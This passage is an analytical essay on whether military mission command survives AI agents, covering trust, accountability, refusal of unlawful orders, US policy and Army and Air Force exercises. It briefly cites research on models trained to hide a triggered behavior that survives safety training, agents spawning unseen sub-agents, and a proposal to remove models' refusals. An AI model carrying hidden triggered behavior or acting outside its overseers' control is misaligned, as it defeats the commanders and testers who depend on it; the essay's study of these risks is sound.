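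The commander and the captain can each let the other down. A captain who wrecks the ford through carelessness has misused the freedom he was given. If the commander disowns a captain who made a sensible guess, that captain and any others who hear about it will wait for orders next time. At an Army symposium that C4ISRNET covered in 2019, Benjamin Jensen called mission command "a management of trust" and asked whether it could survive if algorithms made more of the choices. He has since argued that AI can strengthen it.

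### Trusting and relying

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*. We can rely on clocks, bridges and other people's habits without trusting them. Trust, in her account, means depending on someone's goodwill, which is why that person can betray it. In her example, neighbors who used Immanuel Kant's regular habits as a clock might be disappointed if he slept in one day, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because they had relied on his routine rather than his goodwill.

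A commander is disappointed when the timer on a demolition charge fails, and he gets a better timer, but he feels let down by a captain who falls asleep, because the captain knew that others depended on him and should have treated that as a reason to stay awake. As far as anyone can tell, an AI agent has no goodwill toward its commander. It also doesn't risk a career or a life on his promise to stand by it.

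A commander could write into an agent's instructions that he will forgive honest mistakes, and this might make a language model act more boldly. But other wording could have the same effect, and if he replaced the agent after its first error, the broken promise would not matter to it. A human captain's boldness depends on whether he trusts the commander to keep that promise, and the commander needs months to earn that trust.

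Trust matters even when an agent gets results, because it helps a commander predict what a subordinate will do in a situation that nobody has rehearsed. Trust also encourages a human subordinate to take initiative, but an agent doesn't need that encouragement, since its designers can adjust how readily it acts. Trust is harder to replace as a basis for prediction.

Suppose the agent completes 300 realistic trials without a serious error. At 95% confidence, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, and that limit applies only to missions that resemble the trials. By the same calculation, a captain whose commander has watched him make 20 good decisions could have an error rate as high as 14%. The commander might still reasonably prefer to send the captain into an unfamiliar situation, because he believes the captain cares what happens to the battalion and will keep its purpose in mind.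 He may be wrong about the captain, but he has no comparable belief about the agent, so he needs many more trials of it, with odder cases.

Even many trials can miss a fault that appears only under particular conditions. Nichols cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained models to hide a behavior, and the behavior survived safety training. Such a model could pass all 300 trials and then fail when the enemy triggered the hidden behavior.

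### Is confidence enough?

Bunker accepts that machines can be competent but, like Hepworth and colleagues, rules out mutual trust with them. Hepworth and colleagues keep only the commander's one-way confidence in the machine. They use a definition of trust as confidence that a system will be reliable in its intended use, which Baier would call reliance. They also cite research showing that a robot's performance affects people's trust in it more than their own traits or the surroundings do.

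Other officers think armies can build trust in machines. In the U.S. Army's summary of his paper, Captain Nathanial Catt defines trust as a warfighter's belief that a system will help achieve the commander's intent when there is risk. Too much trust leads people to misuse an unreliable system, and too little leads them to ignore a good one. He wants software to provide explanations to prevent both. Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Taylor (2025), in the same collection, wants engineers to build trust into the system from the start. He also wants operators to "trust but verify" and to learn about human-machine trust before they use the system.

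Michael (2020), in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that all seven principles suit weapons that select and engage targets on their own. He values the principles because they keep the commander as the final decision-maker and focus attention on people and trust. That is a good reason to use them to guide the officers who employ such weapons, but it doesn't show that the weapon can fill the subordinate's role.

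Much of this disagreement is about words. Catt and Taylor use "trust" for what Hepworth and colleagues call "confidence", and all of them want commanders to base it on evidence. The word still matters, because an officer told to "trust" a system may give it the benefit of the doubt, as he would a colleague. He should instead ask who tested it, in what conditions and how recently, as he would with a new type of radio.

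A harder question is whether mission command still works when one party can offer only reliability. Fazekas (2023), in *Mission Command and Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether its principles can apply in the same way when autonomous weapons and AI systems serve as subordinates. He holds that every principle is essential and that an army can't fully practise mission command without all of them. He notes that NATO's 2022 doctrine treats trust and mutual understanding as the fundamentals on which the other principles rest. If he is right, and machines can't take part in mutual trust, an army must either say that it practises mission command only among its people or write a different principle for machines.

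It seems better to keep the term "mutual trust" for people than to extend it to machines. A principle for machines would have to cover testing, limits and supervision, which armies already have words for. Keeping the term for people would also remind commanders that they owe their captains something they don't owe the software.

Confidence based on tests depends on the quality of the testing, and the Pentagon's record is uneven. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, which surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten included tools for identifying targets and for improving tactical decisions.

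Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their system in the field. Four said their system's requirements weren't aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps teach those tenets could hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample, so the figures are weak evidence about the other projects. But a commander can't have well-founded confidence in a system that nobody monitors after delivery, since later updates and new enemy tactics can make the original tests irrelevant.

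### When a model helped write the assessment

AI may also affect trust between officers. Suppose the captain sends the battalion a clear, well-argued assessment that the enemy will cross at the ford before noon. Until recently, the commander would have learned from it both what the enemy might do and how well the captain thinks. If a language model drafted the assessment, he learns much less about the captain.

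Suppose half of all captains have good judgment. Without a model, the good ones write a clear assessment 90% of the time and the others 30%. A commander who receives a clear assessment from a captain he doesn't know should raise his estimate that the captain has good judgment from 50% to 75%. With a model's help, the good captains write clearly 95% of the time and the others 90%. A clear assessment should then raise his estimate only to 51%.

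The assessment might be more accurate than one the captain would have written alone, so the commander could rely on it more without trusting the captain any more than before. But he learns less from it about the captain's judgment, which makes it harder to decide how much to delegate next time. He can recover some of that information by asking the captain what would change his mind, since a captain who forwarded a draft without thinking the problem through usually can't explain that.

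The same problem affects orders going down. The captain will take the requirement that the ford be "usable afterwards" seriously if he knows his commander chose those words. But if he suspects that a model wrote them, he may wonder whether they are a real constraint or just a stock phrase.

Two more of the papers summarized by the U.S. Army suggest other ways AI could damage trust between echelons. Majors Minnenne Holloway and Bridget Pantaleon (2024) point to biased data, systems that don't work together, and algorithms that drift from what their engineers intended. If the battalion's software and the company's software give different pictures of the enemy, each officer may conclude that the other has misread the situation. Major Wayne Sletten (2024) worries that nobody can see how a system turned its data into a recommendation. A captain who can't explain his assessment gives the commander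 little reason to accept it, even when it is right.

Several studies are relevant to this question, but they don't answer it. According to Hepworth and colleagues, Lushenko and Sparrow found in 2024 that US military cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where people directed the machines than in one where the machines directed the people. The West Point aircraft experiment, in which it hardly mattered whether advice came from an AI or a person, suggests that commanders might not discount an assessment just because a model was involved. But the cadets in that experiment were judging an adviser they would never work with again, and had no reason to ask whether it deserved more responsibility.

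Michael describes a survey by Macdonald and Schneider in which soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than aircraft with a crew on board. Soldiers with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. Drones at the time generally had human pilots who sat far from the fight, so the soldiers may have doubted the equipment or the pilots, who didn't share their danger. Experience with drones may have reassured some soldiers, or those who already liked drones may have used them more.

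A direct test would give battalion commanders the same assessment but different accounts of how it was written. Some would hear that the captain wrote it himself, some that he corrected a model's draft, and some that he forwarded the draft unread. The researchers would then ask each commander whether he accepted the assessment. They would also ask whether he would let that captain make the next decision alone, which matters more for mission command.

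Commanders can deal with one part of the problem before the results are in. A captain who uses a model needs to know beforehand what his commander will count as an honest mistake. The commander might promise to back anyone who checked a recommendation before following it, and anyone who overrode one for a reason he could state. Without a promise like this, the captain can't tell whether the old assurance about good-faith errors still covers him.

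### Who answers for an agent?

When a commander delegates to a captain, the captain answers for how he uses his authority, and the commander answers for granting it and for the result. Nichols argues that an AI agent breaks this arrangement because it can be given a task but can't answer for how the task is done. An agent "has no career to end" and, in law, no guilty mind. The commander therefore also has to answer for what the captain would have answered for.

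| After a serious failure | Human captain | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what happened | Investigators question him, though he may forget or shade the truth | Investigators read the log, though the agent's own explanation may be wrong |
| Preventing a repeat | The commander retrains or relieves him | Engineers retrain or withdraw the model |
| Effect on others | Other captains see the consequences and take more care | Other copies keep the fault until someone fixes them |
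| Who answers for it | The captain and the commander | The commander, and perhaps those who built or certified the agent |

The burden of responsibility grows if agents create other agents and give them tasks that no person wrote. A commander can know ten captains fairly well, but if he has ten agents that each start 20 more, he is responsible for 210 subordinates and doesn't know that most of them exist.

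Some scholars therefore see a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does serious harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Hepworth and colleagues disagree, arguing that a chain of responsibility always exists because people design the machine, approve it and decide to deploy it. Nichols mentions a case that supports their view. Three of Anthropic's evaluations caused real-world incidents because a configuration mistake gave the models internet access that they had been told they lacked. An investigator could trace that failure to people without having to decide what the models intended.

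But a court would still have to decide how much each person in the chain is to blame. Suppose the agent at the river passes every test and obeys every written limit, but misreads one shadow and kills a family in the farmhouse. The commander who sent it, the officer who certified it and the engineers who trained it may all have acted reasonably. The law usually holds a commander responsible for subordinates' crimes if he knew or had reason to know about them and failed to act. That rule fits badly here because the agent can't form the intent that would make the killing a crime.

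An army can reduce this problem by making the commander answer for his own choices instead of the agent's. He can be at fault for sending an untested agent, ignoring a warning or giving the agent a task it has no record of doing. This resembles the Army's distinction between accepting risk and gambling. There would still be some deaths for which no individual deserves punishment, as there are with human error in war, and the state would have to answer for those.

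Machines do have an advantage when investigators want to know what happened. A captain under fire may not remember what he saw or in what order. An agent can record every report it received and every action it took, along with the time and the model version. Investigators could also rerun the same model in the same situation with one detail changed, such as the shadow removed, to see whether it would have fired, which they can't do with a captain.

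Nichols considers a commander and an auditable record necessary for any accountability. A flaw may also be easier to correct across a force of agents than across a force of officers. He compares this to a case in which one officer's misconduct leads to the retesting of an entire missile force. If the agents share a model and the army controls it, engineers who find the fault can retrain every copy.

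A record helps only if someone reads it, and the 210 agents in the example could produce more entries in an hour than a staff could read in a week. The battalion would need software to pick out the entries worth reading, and would then have to rely on that software too. A log also shows what an agent did more clearly than why it did it, and Sletten's worry about opaque systems applies to the investigator as much as to the commander.

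### Refusing an unlawful order

Soldiers swear an oath and have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders. Dash Dalrymple fears losing this check to AI. According to the U.S. Army's summary of his paper, he argues that AI can't understand principles such as military necessity and proportionality, which prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. He would program AI with cautious ethical rules and give its human operators formal training in ethics.

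Language models can now discuss proportionality fluently, so his claim about understanding may be less secure than it looked in 2024. His argument about refusal doesn't depend on that claim. Commercial models do refuse requests, but their developers trained them to, for reasons that may have little to do with the law of war. Nichols objects that vendors build in refusals because they want to limit their liability or satisfy a foreign government. He wants military engineers to remove the refusals that get in the way, train the models on the law of war, and have officials test each changed model before a unit receives it.

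His complaint is reasonable, because a model that refuses a lawful order in battle could get people killed. But his remedy shows why a machine's refusal is a weaker safeguard than a soldier's. Whoever controls the model can remove its refusals in advance, without persuading or threatening anyone. A soldier's refusal also carries weight because it puts his career at risk. The model risks nothing, so a commander can more easily dismiss its refusal as a malfunction.

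Replacing people with agents also reduces the number of people who could refuse. Suppose an unlawful attack needs the cooperation of 20 people, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 64%. If agents do most of the work and only three people take part, that chance falls to 14%. These figures are invented, and real refusals aren't independent, since one often encourages another. A single refusal may not stop the attack, but it can cause a delay, and it leaves a witness.

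Many soldiers have obeyed criminal orders. A fixed technical limit, such as one that stops a weapon from firing at a marked hospital, could prevent some crimes that frightened or angry people would commit. It would work best if the commander who gives the orders couldn't lift it alone. An army could require a second officer outside that command, or a lawyer, to approve any change. People would still decide whether to refuse, and the commander would find it harder to bypass them.

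### What the US government has decided

US policy holds commanders responsible for what their AI systems do, but it has not yet settled how much those systems may do alone. The current rule, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't clearly define "appropriate", a complaint Michael made about the same phrase in an earlier edition.

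America's allies word their standards differently. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the American standard with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and with NATO's principles, which call for appropriate judgment and care and for clear human responsibility. These requirements differ in practice, because an officer can exercise judgment before launching an agent and take responsibility after it returns without overseeing what it does in between. In a mixed force, one ally might accept that and another might not.

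In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, which covers how the US armed forces decide what to fire at. The document is unclassified but unpublished, and the main account of it is a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

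The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A commander remains responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in his area, and for following the law of war, whatever automated tools he uses. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own. This doesn't strictly conflict with the new chapter, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter describes a possible future. But holding a commander equally responsible would be less fair if he only monitored attacks that AI initiated, because he would have less control over them.

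The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) followed on June 5. In it, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 so that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and ordered yearly reviews afterward. He also required that no company be able to disable or restrict a system the military depends on. Commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable", though this passage is about civil liberties, including free speech and privacy, not mistakes in battle. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, assess a policy that keeps accountability within the military chain of command and gives outside regulators no such role.

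The memorandum's definitions count against Nichols's view that agents which "respect" the chain of command must be subordinates. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals" who exercise authority to accomplish a lawful objective. An agent can respect this chain without belonging to it, as long as it doesn't bypass the people in it. The word "lawful" also gives some support to building agents to refuse unlawful orders, although the memorandum doesn't mention such refusals.

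The memorandum also requires AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it as needed. Nobody can do either while the agent at the river is out of contact. A strict reading of the requirement would rule out the missions where a commander most needs an agent that can act on intent. The updated directive could resolve this by allowing a cut-off agent to act within limits that people set beforehand and requiring it to stop when it reaches them.

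The 90 days ended on September 3, 2026. As of early December, no updated directive appeared to be public, and the 2023 edition still seemed to be in force. Congress has been working on its own rule. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep authority over lethal force with people.

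Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will bring the military's drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Vincent reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027. The project's leaders say that if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary can delegate authorities he already has. The new commander could take charge before anyone has explained what "appropriate" judgment or respect for the chain of command requires of the systems the commander will be responsible for.

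Even an updated directive may miss much of the AI that affects command. The current one covers weapon systems, and Nichols notes that it excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system and should be included in the definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favors an update over a complete rewrite. Under CSIS's wider definition, the rules would cover an agent that picks a battalion's targets, but an agent that drafts the battalion's orders could still fall outside them, even though a captain might have to risk his company on those orders.

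## What happened when headquarters used AI tools in exercises and in war?

While officials work out the rules, American headquarters have been using AI tools in exercises and Ukraine's forces have been using them in combat. These cases could show whether commanders with such tools delegate more or less than before. But most of the published results are about speed, and no army appears to have published how many decisions each echelon made with and without the tools.

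### Planning with a language model at the War College

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two events at which Army officers worked with a language model in July 2025. In one, at the US Army War College, officers on a course for staffs of theater armies, the Army's headquarters for whole regions, played a wargame set in the Pacific. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organizers discouraged the team from using Donovan at first because an earlier experiment had gone badly. The team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed.

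The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players realized this about thirty minutes into the game, and even then one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the delay nearly made the team lose the game.

This fits the findings of laboratory studies of automation bias, and it happened to staff officers with a real planning problem. But it was one team in one game, and Wilcox and Metcalf don't say how a team without the model did. People also forget about resources when they plan without AI, and this team did eventually catch the error.

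In the other event, Army strategists in training drafted American policy after an imagined Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought was an important omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't reason about situations without precedent. The exercise is poor evidence for that, because the students missed Taiwan too and the scenario didn't mention it. The students' final proposal was also far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so in that respect they didn't stick to it.

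Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They cite the earlier experiment with theater army staff officers, in which language models were unreliable at calculation, geography and remembering long material. GPT-4o is now an old model, so those weaknesses need retesting. The player's deference might well persist even if newer models no longer have them. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that uncritical use of AI threatens mission command, but they report only how groups of planners thought, not which echelon decided.

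### A division on a shared network

The Army's largest trial involves Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), its new battlefield network. The 4th Infantry Division in Colorado has tested it since September 2025 in a series of exercises called Ivy Sting. In the second exercise, in November, software searched drone video for a target and passed what it found to the people directing the guns. When a reporter asked how much faster this made firing, Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, said it was faster but that he had no measurement, according to the U.S. Army's transcript. The software had been trained for a week to recognize old vehicles on the firing range as tanks, and it was looking for a single target in a roughly known place. The test showed that the parts worked together, but it provided little evidence of how well the software would find a hidden enemy.

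*Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes a process in which the software nominates targets and the commander decides whether to fire. The article doesn't specify which commander. One of its photographs shows two soldiers waiting for a fire mission "from division headquarters", so the order sometimes came from that level. That may be normal for a division's artillery and doesn't mean the software moved the decision there. Still, the photograph is one of the few hints in any account of these exercises about which level of command made the decision.

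The fourth Ivy Sting, which ended in early February 2026, came closer to testing mission command. Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026) reports that a simulated jammer cut a cavalry squadron off from the division's cloud servers. The squadron could still follow the battle and carry out its tasks. It found the jammer without a satellite feed and destroyed it with mortars. Once the link returned, the squadron's data merged with the division's.

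At least some of the software keeps working when a unit loses radio contact. But the squadron was carrying out tasks it already had, so the exercise didn't test disciplined initiative. To do that, it would have had to make one of those tasks pointless while the radios were down, and then record what the squadron did.

Ellis also said the software now gave him what he used to get from an hour-long staff meeting. Sensors on a tank and several other vehicles reported their fuel and ammunition directly. This could fix a problem observed by the Mission Command Training Program, which runs the Army's exercises for division and corps staffs. Working groups often met at the wrong time for a fast battle, and their results were out of date by the time commanders used them, according to a passage that Small Wars Journal quotes.

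But a meeting also lets officers explain the figures. An officer whose tanks are low on fuel can say that he plans to stop at noon anyway. A general who sees only the fuel level may send trucks the officer doesn't want, or ask why he let it fall. The training program would be a good place to count how often this happens. *FY 25 Mission Command Training Program* (Mower, Sabella and colleagues, 2026) gathers the program's observations from five large exercises in fiscal 2025. One chapter covers experimentation, one covers the main observations overall, and six cover the warfighting functions, such as intelligence and logistics. Sorting by function helps a division see whether its logistics are improving, but a reader interested in delegation would want the decisions sorted by who made them.

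In May 2026 the division held a larger exercise, Ivy Mass, in which a red team attacked the network. *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) lists the exercise's goals, which included shortening the time from sensor to decision, speeding up decisions, and reducing the mental load on soldiers, but gives no results for any of them. It reports that every forward observer, the soldier who spots targets for the artillery, had a device connected to the division's main system. The connection lets observers get help from people far up the chain of command, who can also see what the observers see.

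### The desert exercise of July 2026

More than 8,500 of the division's soldiers then took NGC2 to Fort Irwin in California for Project Convergence Capstone 6, a ten-day exercise against a live opposing force. Ellis thought the common picture of friendly and enemy positions really worked, because it helped the division move forces and direct fire faster, according to Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026). DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that soldiers liked the location tracking and some of the AI applications, but said that connections dropped fairly often, some applications lacked data they needed and equipment overheated. Some of them cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

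A scout platoon showed what looks like the initiative that mission command requires. After the platoon lost all but one of its armored vehicles, its few remaining soldiers hid in a valley and used a drone to destroy enemy vehicles as they passed. However, DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* found no soldier who could confirm that the drones were on the new network, although one manufacturer said that its drone was. The platoon may therefore have succeeded without any help from NGC2.

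The same scouts shared their airspace with the rest of the division, so they could fly their drones only until another aircraft needed it. The drones let a lieutenant see farther, but unlike binoculars, which he could use without permission, they made him depend on a schedule he didn't control.

In the desert, the Army's Test and Evaluation Command matched soldiers' comments with system logs, and more than 100 assessors took part, according to the U.S. Army's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*. The Army could have learned a good deal about delegation from this, since such logs might show who gave an order and who changed it. But when DefenseScoop asked, the command was still working on its results and had nothing to share.

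The Army had already announced on July 29, the day the exercise ended, that NGC2 was ready to spread to more units, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). Ellis called the system "functional but not optimized". Joe Welch, the official in charge of buying it, told reporters that software for higher echelons is easier to deliver than the radios and small computers that units in the field need. If the Army fields the easier parts first, higher headquarters will have a better picture of the battlefield before units in the field do.

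The closest thing to an outside check is *Army Modernization* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress that draws on the Army's own test reports. One of those reports, on the January and February exercise, found progress in AI and called the communications resilient, but added that the exercise hadn't fully stressed them. The auditors' main complaints are that the Army has no estimate of NGC2's lifetime cost and no detailed schedule for the 11 divisions and four corps it hopes to equip by the end of fiscal 2032. They didn't set out to measure whether command had become more centralized.

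### The Air Force's planning contests

The US Air Force has published more numbers than the Army. In 2025 it ran three experiments called DASH, in which software teams had about two weeks to build planning tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force says the tools in the first experiment made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people make. The table gives the main figures from the other two.

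| | People alone | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, time to produce plans | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3, time to produce plans | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| DASH-3, share of plans that would work | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The DASH-2 figures come from Major General Robert Claude, who told reporters that not all of the machine's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The official release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more positive, reporting that the software was about as accurate as people and produced 30 times as many options. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also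 notes the difference in tone between the general and the release.

Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, which is more than any commander can read. One tool's recommendations were valid only 70% of the time, though a later adjustment might have raised this above 90%. At 70%, 90 of every 300 plans would be bad, and finding subtle errors takes an expert. If checking took a minute per plan, the expert would need five hours for a single problem and about 100 hours to check one hour of the software's output.

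DASH-3 looks better, but its figures are initial ones from Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the program. They compare the best of the tools with typical people, so the average tool may have done much worse. Henley doesn't explain in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* who judged whether a plan would work or how many plans they judged. Trained operators also produced unworkable plans more than half the time, which is odd and could mean that the task was unfamiliar or the standard unusually strict. And the simulation couldn't fully represent weather, which Claude had given as an example of what the earlier tools got wrong, so the organizers introduced it by hand.

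British and Canadian operators took part in DASH-3, one of the few published results with allied forces. An American lieutenant who had been skeptical said some of the machine's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. That may be a fair description of how such tools help, but the War College team also started from a machine's plan and then spent half an hour finding which part was wrong.

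DASH-2 compared crews working alone with crews using the tools, and Air Force researchers recorded the operators' workload. That is a better design than the Army's accounts of NGC2 describe. But each DASH tests a single step in planning. Nobody in it commands a subordinate unit that could have made the decision instead, so even perfect figures would not be evidence about delegation.

### Maven and DELTA in use

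The most quoted figure for Maven comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Matei and Reed repeat a public report that processing satellite images for strike recommendations once took 12 hours and now takes less than a minute. Later in the same article, they say the time fell from hours to "mere minutes". They don't say how many images or targets were involved or who measured the times, so the figure is best read as a claim by the system's users that it is much faster.

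Even if the figure is exact, it covers only one step, image processing. Suppose getting approval for a strike takes two more hours. The whole process then falls from 14 hours to about two and becomes seven times faster, while image processing alone is at least 720 times faster. Nearly all the remaining time is the wait for approval. A corps commander could shorten that wait by letting a brigade approve its own strikes, or by keeping the decision and approving recommendations faster, and Scarlet Dragon's published figure would be the same either way.

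Ukraine uses its DELTA system in a real war against a capable enemy. DELTA began as a digital map, and the whole Ukrainian military now uses it. One of its applications, Avengers, searches thousands of video streams at once for enemy equipment, and another, Vezha, helps analysts sort through drone footage. Matei and Reed consider DELTA compelling evidence for AI in command. At a NATO trial in July 2024, it worked with 15 command systems from ten countries, which is some outside confirmation that it can share data with allies. The trial doesn't show that Ukrainian units make better decisions with DELTA or that captains make more of the decisions.

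A war also has no comparison group. Ukraine has changed its drones, tactics and units while developing DELTA, so nobody can tell from results at the front what the software contributed. Matei and Reed's scene with Captain Shevchenko doesn't show who approved his strike. If a commander close to the front did, the scene illustrates delegation, but if the request went to a distant headquarters that could now answer in seconds, it illustrates nearly the opposite.

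No British, Australian or German exercise appears to have published figures on who decided, either. Lacdan (2026), in *LANPAC 2026*, reports that I Corps, which is next in line for NGC2, recently held an exercise that coordinated attacks by forces on land and in other domains, and that Army leaders said around the same time that AI empowers commanders. That may be true, but the term covers both captains and corps commanders, so it is unclear which of them AI empowers.

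### Why faster plans don't mean more delegation

Suppose planning software takes eight seconds to produce ten plans for stopping the enemy at a ford. In one battalion, the software runs at headquarters, and the battalion commander picks a plan for the captain to carry out. In another, it runs on the captain's device, and he picks a plan himself within the commander's intent. Both battalions report ten options in eight seconds, although the captain chose the plan only in the second.

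Faster planning can even hide a loss of delegation. When headquarters needed 20 minutes to produce a plan, it had to leave the captain any decision that couldn't wait that long. If it can produce one in eight seconds, it can make that decision itself in time. The exercise report would record a faster and perhaps better decision, but not that the captain used to make it.

### An exercise that would show who decided

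To find out, an army would run the same exercise with the tool and without it. Suppose several battalions each fight two similar battles against the same opposing force. Half use the tool in the first battle and half in the second, so that practice doesn't favor either condition. Each battle includes 40 planned events that require a decision, such as a bridge that is already down. For each event, observers record who made the decision, who had the authority to make it, and whether anyone higher up changed it.

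The table shows invented results for one battalion, with two ways the tool might affect it.

| | Without the tool | With the tool, if it spreads decisions | With the tool, if it centralizes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to produce a plan | 20 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Decisions made by companies | 20 | 26 | 12 |
| Decisions made by the battalion | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Decisions made by the brigade | 6 | 4 | 18 |
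| Company decisions that a superior reversed | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Planted bad recommendations that officers rejected, out of 10 | Not applicable | 8 | 4 |
| Cut-off units that still achieved the purpose, out of 12 | 8 | 9 | 5 |

The tool saves the same amount of time in the last two columns, so an army that measured only planning time would report equal success in both.

Observers who count reversals should note whether the superior knew something the captain didn't. If a captain is about to crater a ford without knowing that the battalion needs it at noon, the battalion is right to stop him. Observers should also count unrequested advice, because a captain whose colonel calls every ten minutes may stop making decisions even if no one ever reverses him.

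The last two rows test whether officers can still think for themselves. As in a well-designed reliance drill, the planted recommendations should be mixed with a larger number of good ones. The links should fail without warning, and some of the units that lose them should be left with orders that no longer make sense. Umpires who don't know which units had been using the tool would judge whether each unit achieved the commander's purpose.

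One battalion wouldn't be enough, because with 40 decisions in each battle, chance alone could change the companies' share by about 22 percentage points, which is more than either change in the table. Six battalions would reduce that to about nine points if every decision were independent, but the same few officers make many of the decisions, so the army would need more than six. Ten days in the desert is too short to lose a habit, so the army should also repeat the exercise after the units have used the tool for some months.

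*AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that faculty at the Command and General Staff College had language models play the higher headquarters in a student exercise. A model in that role could make it cheaper and easier to compare captains, because it could give each of them the same orders and stay silent at the same points. It couldn't show whether a real brigade commander with a live map would leave his captains alone. Testing that requires real brigade commanders, preferably ones who don't know their interventions are being counted.

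The Army already has much of what it would need for the test, including assessors and system logs. The 4th Infantry Division has more Ivy Sting exercises planned and may put the whole division in the field again in 2027. Running the half of the test without the tool would be harder to arrange, because a division that has spent two years learning to fight with NGC2 will be reluctant to switch it off.
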